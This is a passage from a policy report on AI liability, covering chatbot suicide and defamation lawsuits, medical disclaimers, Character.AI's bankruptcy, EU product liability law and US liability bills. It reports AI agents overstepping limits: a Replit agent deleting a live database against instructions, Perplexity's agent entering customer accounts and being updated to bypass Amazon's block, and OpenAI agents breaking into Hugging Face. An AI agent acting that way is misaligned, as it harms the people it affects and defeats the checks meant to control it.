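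Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. These suits aren't good evidence that the changes failed, because families often sue long after the events and more people use ChatGPT each year.

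### Whether the answers became safer

Measuring a chatbot's replies would give better evidence than listing its new features. OpenAI published some measurements in October 2025, in a post called *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August. That would be a large improvement, cutting unacceptable answers from 23% to 9%, but OpenAI chose the conversations and decided what counted as acceptable.

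An outside test of the earlier version was less favourable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse to GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful, and 53% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that the test had used its developer interface (API), which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that it predated the October update.

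Both tests can be right. OpenAI released the August model before the Raine lawsuit and the October update after it, so on these figures the model may have become worse and then better. One would expect that order if the lawsuit had an effect, but OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians on the update and may have started that work before August.

Neither test can show how many people suffered less harm. People also disagree about whether chatbots should refuse more often. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss suicide, and in 2024 told them to keep the conversation going and offer support instead. They say OpenAI removed a safeguard to keep users engaged. Some clinicians would answer that a chatbot that abruptly stops responding can leave a distressed person worse off. A researcher who counted only refusals might therefore record a dangerous change as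 an improvement.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In defamation cases, the easiest response has been to block the chatbot from discussing one subject. In spring 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed it. He never had to file the suit. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write his name.

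Few people noticed that ChatGPT was blocking certain names until late 2024, when users found that "David Mayer" was one of them. OpenAI unblocked the name, saying one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. Several other names stayed blocked, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had complained that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him.

Of all the changes in this section, blocking the name of Hood, an Australian mayor, is the most clearly linked to a legal threat, because OpenAI had no other obvious reason to do it. It is also among the least useful because, in the terms of the theory section, it was a precaution against a particular claimant rather than against the harm. It stopped ChatGPT repeating false claims about Hood, but left it just as likely to invent them about everyone else and made it useless to anyone with the same name.

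The courts haven't pushed OpenAI much further. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a charity. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, Walters had lost nothing, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes. Walters had in effect argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was careless in itself. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable however much care it took, which isn't what negligence means. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree over a similar question, whether negligence covers the decision to release a model at all, and the court took the view Weil had predicted.

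*Walters* also shows a weakness of histories like these. People rarely write about lawsuits that changed nothing, so a collection of well-known cases will exaggerate how often lawsuits lead companies to change their products.

Some changes have little to do with the original complaint. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had falsely said he took part in the January 2021 Capitol riot. They settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias. Companies have also made changes without being sued. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that its model Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from a website where the public could try it but left it available to developers.

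The best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot involved a much smaller loss. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

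Reporters who checked after the ruling couldn't find the chatbot on Air Canada's website. The airline didn't explain why, and the timing is weak evidence that the ruling was the cause. A year before the ruling, when Moffatt sent in a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline would update it. An award of C$812 would hardly worry an airline unless many other passengers also claimed, and most people won't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

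### Medical warnings that disappeared

Companies have also become less cautious without any change in the law. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images. They counted the answers that contained a medical disclaimer, meaning a statement that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count answers that only told the user to see a doctor.

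| | Earliest models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

No legislature or court had given chatbot companies new protection for medical answers in those years. If anything, the first lawsuits over chatbots should have made the companies more careful. Competition is a plausible reason for the fall in warnings, since users tend to find repeated warnings annoying. The models also became more accurate, which may have made warnings seem less necessary. The companies may not have decided to remove the warnings, because training a model on the answers people prefer could also make warnings less common.

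Whatever the cause, a visible precaution almost disappeared while the liability rules stayed the same. Changes that follow a lawsuit are often smaller, so researchers can't assume the lawsuit caused them.

The fall in disclaimers may not have made users less safe. A disclaimer like "I am not a doctor" doesn't correct a wrong dose, and people learn to ignore warnings they see every day. The companies may not have lost much legal protection either, because their terms of service still contain similar disclaimers. When *MIT Technology Review* asked OpenAI about the study, the company pointed to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing illness.

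OpenAI strengthened those terms in October 2025, forbidding customers to use its services for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Some news sites took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, but the company's head of health AI said its behaviour had not changed. OpenAI could therefore cite the new wording in court, but patients got no added protection from it.

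Courts may soon have to decide how much legal protection such terms give. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man's claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. If such claims succeed, OpenAI could respond by making medical answers more accurate, by refusing to give them, or by restoring the disclaimers, which would be by far the cheapest option.

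### What claimants can recover from Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems were probably enough to bankrupt it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites court documents showing that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. The clearest effect of the lawsuits was to deter buyers who might have rescued the company.

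The case shows how little a judgment-proof company can pay. It had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). The auction in December should add to that:

| Source | Cash |
|---|---|
| In the bank on filing | $59.4m |
| Sale of the app | $24.7m |
| Licence for Disney, the part still unpaid | $12.5m |
| **Total** | **$96.6m** |

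The figure for the app comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company values the winning bid at more than $32 million, including the non-cash part. Disney is paying $20 million, $7.5 million of which it paid before the bankruptcy.

The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. At that rate, it would lose about $21 million between filing for bankruptcy and completing the sales at the end of December, though its wage bill has since fallen. That would leave around $75 million. Bankruptcy lawyers and bankers are normally among the first to be paid, and suppliers, states and injured users would compete for the rest. For comparison, the Miami jury in the Tesla case valued the harm from one death and one serious injury at about $129 million.

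Suppose $50 million remains to pay $500 million in valid claims. Each claimant would receive 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would get $1 million. If the company had prevented that family's loss, the other claims would still have taken the whole $50 million. A company that expected this would have had no financial reason to prevent the loss.

Claimants can't pursue the app's new owner for the rest. The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company is seeking to sell its assets free and clear of all claims. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the buyer's November contract went further, requiring the court to find that the buyer had no liability for anything that passed between users and the chatbots before the sale. This may not be bad for victims, because a buyer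 that had to take on old claims would have paid less or not bid at all. But the characters and models remain in use, while liability for what happened before the sale stays with a company that has almost nothing left.

Some victims may not learn of the case in time. Character.AI told the court that its 163 million users were not creditors, so it planned to notify them through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A parent who hasn't yet connected a child's illness with the app is unlikely to see either.

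The families who settled in January 2026 did better because Character.AI had insurance and its co-defendant, Google, had far more money. Character.AI's bank records show repayments from insurers for "certain legal settlements". If Google's experience makes large developers reluctant to license models to small companion apps, those apps could lose their suppliers, as implant makers did in the 1990s.

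Most of Character.AI's value had left the company before anyone sued. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to Character.AI's investors. Garcia filed her claim two months later. The deal had the same effect as moving money out of a dangerous subsidiary, though nothing suggests that the companies arranged it to avoid lawsuits.

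The bankruptcy also affects how safe the app is now. Of 86 employees at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs at Disney. Eighteen remained in mid-October, six of them working on safety, and the company expected only eight to stay until the end of the case. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale because of children's private conversations. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says it won't transfer the accounts of users under 18 and that the buyer will uphold its safety standards. However, Rijo found no commitment in the November contract to any safety rules after the sale. The court will consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

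The largest developers have far more money, but little insurance for this kind of claim. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thinks a company can buy. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for future claims. A developer that insures itself bears its own losses, which avoids moral hazard, but no insurer checks its work.

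### Agents that delete data or enter without permission

A customer's public complaint can lead a company to change its agent faster than a lawsuit would. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent made by the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. Within days of Lemkin describing this on social media, Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

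That precaution is much like the confirmation step in the florist's case, and it protects every Replit customer. But Lemkin had a large audience and was the kind of customer Replit wanted, and the florist had neither advantage. People with no connection to an agent's developer have to rely more on the law, and they first have to find out whose agent it was.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' password-protected accounts while posing as an ordinary browser. It also said that it blocked the agent in August, and that Perplexity released an update within a day to get around the block. Perplexity answered that its users had given permission, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising revenue. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out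 of those accounts, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

Amazon mainly wanted the court to stop the agent. A developer that only has to pay damages can carry on if the activity is worth more to it than the harm it pays for, but a court order ends the activity whatever it is worth. An order can therefore protect a victim whose losses are hard to value, but it can also protect a large company from a useful competitor.

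## European Union law: strict liability for defective software

In the Character.AI case, Garcia had to persuade an American judge that a chatbot app could count as a product. European Union legislation settles that question for software released from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, however careful they were. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, whereas the 1985 directive it replaces left the status of software unclear.

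### Where and when the new rules apply

A directive takes effect through national laws. The 27 member states have until 9 December to pass them, and many will be late. The table combines a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), with later news about Germany and Austria from Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
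| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some other countries may have acted since the survey. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person will generally have to rely on the old rules for now, because a directive binds governments, not companies.

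The new rules also leave out older products. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless its developer later modifies it substantially, for instance with an update that gives it an unplanned new purpose and makes it more dangerous. An update that only makes the model safer would not normally count. Developers therefore have little reason to withhold safety updates to stay under the old rules.

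### One claim, step by step

Suppose that in January 2027 a German company launches a medical advice app built on an American developer's model. A woman in Munich asks how much of a painkiller she can take with her cold remedy. Both contain paracetamol, but the app doesn't account for this, and the dose it recommends damages her liver. Her treatment and lost earnings come to €100,000.

Her first difficulty is that the directive covers software but not information. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a similar claim over an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The app company could argue that it also supplied only information. The woman has a good answer, because the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and holds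 them responsible for harmful behaviour they did not expect, but courts have not yet decided the point. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will also have to decide which software errors justify compensation.

She can sue the app company, because anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name counts as its manufacturer, even if they wrote little of the software. If the model was also defective, she can sue the American developer too, and she can collect the full amount from either company. The developer is not liable if the fault lay in the app's design, for example because the app company had switched off a check on doses. If both companies were outside the EU, she could sue whoever imported the app into the EU or represented its maker there.

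If the app company had instead used a free, open-source model that volunteers had released outside any business, the volunteers would be exempt, and the app company alone would be liable for the model's defects.

To get evidence, she has to show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with a screenshot and her medical records. The court can then order the company to disclose its test results, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.

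She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but other presumptions help her. The court presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. It does the same after an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. A wrong dose that sounds plausible may not be obvious enough. If it isn't, she can argue that the AI is too complex for her to prove the defect. If the court agrees, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and the company must then disprove it. Once the court accepts the defect, it would presume the causal link, because liver damage is a typical result of an overdose.

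These presumptions may work differently across countries. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, Sweden regards them as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice, although avoiding such a reversal is an aim stated in the directive's preamble. Making claims easier to prove could lead companies to test more, even if the definition of a defect stayed the same, because they would expect to pay for more of the harm they cause.

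Suppose the court finds the woman 20% to blame for ignoring the limit on the packet, and a pharmacist 30% to blame for selling her both medicines without asking any questions. Only her own share can reduce what the company owes her, so it would owe her €80,000 and could try to recover some of that from the pharmacist. In an American state where each party pays only for its own share, the company would owe €50,000.

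The new directive forbids caps on liability, which the 1985 directive let countries set for personal injury. It also forbids contract terms that limit what a company owes an injured person, and it removes a rule that made victims bear the first €500 of property damage. The main remaining limit is time, since the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

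The directive doesn't require insurance, so some companies may still be unable to pay the damages they owe. The woman's right to sue the American developer may therefore help her more than the absence of a cap. Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the new rules into their premiums and tightening their conditions, but it gives no figures and sells advice to companies worried about such claims. If the conditions include better testing, insurance could make some manufacturers more careful.

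### How strict the rule really is

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. How strict this test is depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong with the app | What the court has to decide | How strict the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| A bad update corrupted its dosage data | Whether the app departed from its intended design | Strict |
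| It broke a mandatory safety rule | Whether it broke the rule | Nearly strict, though the company can try to show there was no defect |
| It worked as designed, but the design sometimes produces dangerous doses | How safe people can expect such an app to be | Depends on the court |
| It had a flaw that nobody could have detected | Whether the best available science could have revealed the flaw | In most countries, the company doesn't pay |

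The third row will probably matter most for AI. Suppose the app gives ten million answers a year and one in 100,000 recommends a dangerous dose, while pharmacists make such mistakes twice as often. If courts decide that people can expect an app never to recommend a dangerous dose, the company pays for the harm from all 100 bad answers. Twice as many users would mean twice the liability, so the company has reason to consider how widely it offers the app as well as how carefully it builds it.

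If courts instead decide that people can expect the app to be as safe as a pharmacist, the company pays for none of the 100, however widely it sells the app. That test is close to asking whether the design was reasonable. The directive gives some support to each reading. It calls for particularly high expectations of products such as life-sustaining medical devices, but also provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

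Even the more lenient reading differs from negligence, because the court judges the app rather than the company's conduct. A company can't escape liability by showing that it ran every customary test. If poorly trained staff produced an unsafe app, the company pays even if nobody discovers the poor training. The directive therefore still gives companies a reason to take precautions that courts can't observe.

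### Risks that nobody could have detected

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Showing only that it was unaware of the defect is not enough.

The defence may be fairly narrow for AI. Developers know that language models make mistakes, so the app company could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered its app might get a dose wrong. It would have a better argument if the app had failed in a way that no existing test could detect. But the defence also takes account of what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product. If researchers published a suitable test in 2028, the company probably couldn't keep relying on what scientists knew when the app launched in 2027.

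The defence also weakens the incentive to invent such a test. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer had good reason to spend $2 million inventing extended testing. If the defence applies, the developer doesn't have to pay for the harm the test could prevent, as long as the test doesn't exist.

Finland has long excluded the defence, and its draft law continues to do so. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 directive, but has not published a draft of its new law. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists nine countries that are keeping the defence: Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. According to Reed Smith, Germany excludes genetic engineering products from the defence, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients used as instructed.

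Germany and Sweden argue that the defence keeps insurance prices predictable and protects innovation. A country that disagreed could remove it for one category of product, such as medical AI, if it could justify this as proportionate and in the public interest. But Finland has only about 1% of the EU's population, so its rule alone gives a developer little reason to pay for new safety research.

### Which precautions the rules reward

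The directive gives companies a reason to test and to keep the results, because they may need them to rebut a presumption of defect. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's fear that developers will avoid looking for dangers. A European company that never tested its app would have no bad results to disclose, but also little evidence to defend itself with. However, Reed Smith warns that in many member states a company may have to disclose what its own lawyers wrote, which could discourage staff from putting their worries in writing.

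The rules on updates are a clearer improvement. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for harm caused by a lack of necessary safety updates. An update alone does not prove that the earlier version was defective. American medical device makers may have held back new products during lawsuits because they feared that a new product would be treated as proof that the old one was defective. The German company could therefore correct its app's dosage advice during the woman's lawsuit with less risk that the correction would help her win.

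Similarly, a court can take the recall of a dangerous product into account, but the recall doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. Withdrawing an app also keeps it from harming more people, each of whom could claim uncapped damages.

These duties depend on control, however, which could perversely reduce developers' liability for later defects in the kind of release that is hardest to correct. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it and so remains responsible for defects that arise later, but one that posts the weights for anyone to download may lose that ability and, with it, responsibility for those defects. It would still be liable for defects present at release if it released the model as part of its business.

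Disclaimers protect companies much less in the EU than in the United States. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't use its terms of service to escape liability to an injured person. OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without a professional's involvement would therefore protect the company less in Germany than it might in California.

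Refusing to answer remains a safe choice for a company, because an unhelpful product is not defective unless it is also unsafe. An app that refuses every question about doses won't make its maker liable to people who needed the answer. The directive makes an exception for products meant to prevent harm, so an app sold to recognise the signs of a stroke could be defective if it missed them.

### Harm that the directive leaves out

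The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation.

The florist from the first section would therefore recover nothing for the deleted orders and invoices. If the agent had deleted family photographs instead, the florist could claim the cost of restoring them. The man whose agent bought a sponsorship in Davos would also get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not change that. The directive therefore gives makers of medical apps and companion chatbots a much stronger incentive to be cautious than makers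 of agents that mostly put money and business records at risk.

Victims of these other harms usually have to prove negligence under national law. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to make this easier in 2022 with a separate AI Liability Directive. The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court would also, in some cases, have presumed that this failure led to the AI system's harmful output. The florist might have had to show that the software firm had neglected a legal duty to supervise its agent, but not how better supervision would have changed what the agent did.

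The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In a study for the European Parliament that year, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, the law professor Andrea Bertolini criticised both the proposal and the revised product liability rules. Bertolini favoured making a single operator strictly liable to victims of high-risk AI systems. Like the American nuclear scheme, this would spare victims from working out which company was at fault. But the other companies would have less reason to be careful unless the operator could recover money from them or set safety terms in its contracts with them.

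### The debate of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes, and asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already contains a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force.

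*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also defended its decision. A week earlier, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the centre-right is not united. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names the German conservative Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law, in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

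The revised directive already treats an AI system that injures a consumer much like a charger that explodes, so Van Sparrentak's charger is not the best example of a gap. The point about testing is stronger. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and a company couldn't claim compensation under the directive for such an attack. The directive also covers only products that someone has put on the EU market or used there, so an American developer that tested an unreleased model at home could harm people in Europe without being liable under it.

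Kokalari's argument depends on how well regulators enforce the AI Act. As with vaccines, liability does little to increase caution if a regulator already makes companies take the right precautions. The EU's AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and Voss says it is not doing enough about companies that take too few measures against losing control of their models. Even strict enforcement would not compensate the florist, because fines go to the authorities.

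### What the 1985 directive can show

Both sides of the debate could learn from Europe's four decades of strict product liability. In the preamble to the new directive, the European Parliament and Council call the old one "effective and important", but they give no figures on accidents or innovation. They also concede that injured people struggled to gather evidence and obtain compensation. If many valid claims failed, manufacturers faced less liability than the old rule seemed to impose, so the rule probably did less to make them cautious.

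The Commission must evaluate the new directive by December 2030, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Its report must cover costs and benefits, the availability of insurance, and a comparison with other developed countries. Late adoption in some member states probably won't provide a useful natural experiment, because developers are unlikely to make an app less safe in Spain while Spain prepares its law.

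The development risk defence allows a better comparison, because Finland excluded it for many years while Sweden kept it. If the defence protects innovation, companies should have launched fewer novel products in Finland than in Sweden. Researchers would have to study products sold mainly in one country, since a Swedish company that also sells in Finland faces the Finnish rule there.

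## US state and federal bills: from liability shields to strict liability

American law has no counterpart to the EU's new directive. People harmed by AI mostly have to rely on their state's ordinary tort law, and the Trump administration would like to keep it that way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does something nobody asked for, or how careful its developer has to be.

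For now, the rule is probably negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo doubts judges will impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence can still push companies to test more, as it has in computer security. In the worked example, it does so only if courts demand more testing than is usual in the industry.

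Legislators and campaigners have proposed many alternatives:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | After the largest disasters, only developers that were reckless or had no safety plan | Stalled |
| Federal RISE Act | The professional who used the AI, usually not its developer | Not passed |
| California SB 813 | Developers without a safety certificate | Failed to pass in 2025 |
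| California AB 316 | Whoever is liable under existing law, even if the AI acted on its own | In force |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developer and deployer, each for its own share | Starts in January 2027 |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Developers of defective AI systems | Not passed |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers, however careful | In committee |
| Product liability model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers of a defective model | Template for states |
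| Strict liability model bill | Frontier developers, however careful, after a catastrophe | Template for states |
| Federal CLAIM and SAFE AI Acts | Developers whose AI harms third parties | Drafts |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Introduced in October 2026 |

Federal bills that have not passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

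### Shields for publishing a plan

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free the developers of some AI models from liability for "critical harms". It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. A critical harm is at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, resulting either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

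To qualify for the shield, a developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it until release, and publish a report on the model. It would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

Under the threshold, a developer can owe less when its agent does more damage. If an agent breaks into a power company's systems and destroys equipment, the developer is liable under ordinary law if the damage comes to $900 million but owes nothing if it comes to $1.1 billion. A developer that saw the losses approaching $1 billion would have less financial reason to stop them.

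The plan has to summarise how the developer tests for dangers, what results would worry it and what it would then do. But the bill sets no minimum amount of testing, and the developer may black out trade secrets. A developer with a similar plan could instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety rules for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agreement with the agency sets no standard the models must meet, so a developer could keep the shield after a bad result. A developer would not need a new plan for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

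The largest developers would have to do little extra in return, because California's SB 53 already requires them to publish safety frameworks and SB 3444 would accept compliance with another state's similar law.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed it, telling reporters that a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

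In May, OpenAI told Illinois senators that it did not support the shield after all. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said it had backed SB 3444 as a step towards consistent national standards and had said nothing about the liability clause. This explanation is hard to accept, because the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI" and its text requires safety plans only as a condition of the shield. Without the shield, the bill would require almost nothing of developers.

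SB 3444 never left a Senate panel on AI and social media, where it had been since February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. It requires safety frameworks and annual outside audits but offers no liability shield. The auditors check only whether a company follows its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

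The penalties are small. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. In the worked example, a developer that promised extended testing but did only standard testing would save $15 million. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a developer that never promised extended testing could skip it without risking a penalty for breaking that promise.

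The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is a narrower shield. It covers errors made when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish documents describing how the model works, how it should behave and where it tends to fail. According to the copy on congress.wiki, the bill would override state-law claims against a qualifying developer, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

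Under the shield, a patient harmed because a doctor relied on a wrong dose recommended by a model would have to sue the doctor. That might still put some pressure on the developer, because doctors who fear lawsuits want safer tools. Galasso and Luo's 2017 study of device patents is consistent with this. But doctors can judge a model only from its record and the developer's documents. If the doctor had been careful and the model had a hidden flaw, the patient would recover nothing. The shield would also make hospitals and law firms more attractive customers than the public.

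### Shields for meeting a tested standard

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. These bodies, rather than the developers, would have decided what counted as safe enough.

The difference matters a great deal in the worked example, where a developer could release up to four models a year:

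| Rule | Testing | Models released | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield for publishing any plan | None | 4 | $160m |
| The same, but courts consider it reckless to skip standard testing | Standard | 4 | $80m |
| Shield for extended testing; strict liability without it | **Extended** | 3 | **$6m** |
| Shield for extended testing; negligence without it, and courts accept custom | Standard | 4 | $80m |
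| No shield, strict liability | **Extended** | 2 | **$4m** |

In the first row, the developer writes a plan that promises no extra testing, follows it and owes nothing. In the third row, it spends $25 million per release on extended testing because it would otherwise also have to pay for the harm.

The fourth row shows a weakness in any voluntary certificate. A developer that already owes nothing under negligence has no reason to pay for extra testing to earn a shield, so a demanding certificate attracts only developers that expect to be liable without it. A cheap certificate would be popular but would protect the public much less.

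The closest existing parallel to a liability shield for AI is the one for medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, which seems to have removed an obstacle to new products. A shield for AI would probably speed up releases too, and encourage developers to allow riskier uses such as biological research. It might also reduce testing, depending on who set the standard. Private certifiers, unlike the FDA, might compete for customers, and cyber insurers that did so often stopped insisting on basic precautions.

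Other legislators have adopted the idea of private testers. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme for them in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also refers to "independent verification organizations". A pilot could show whether such tests predict accidents, which a legislature should know before it lets certification replace anyone's right to sue.

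### Rules based on fault

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the system did not cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The law does not cap liability or require insurance.

AB 316 probably has little effect on testing or releases. Ramakrishnan found that the developers sued so far have relied on other defences, and the Air Canada tribunal needed no statute to reject an argument similar to the one AB 316 bars. The law mainly prevents that bad argument from succeeding later, when agents act with less supervision.

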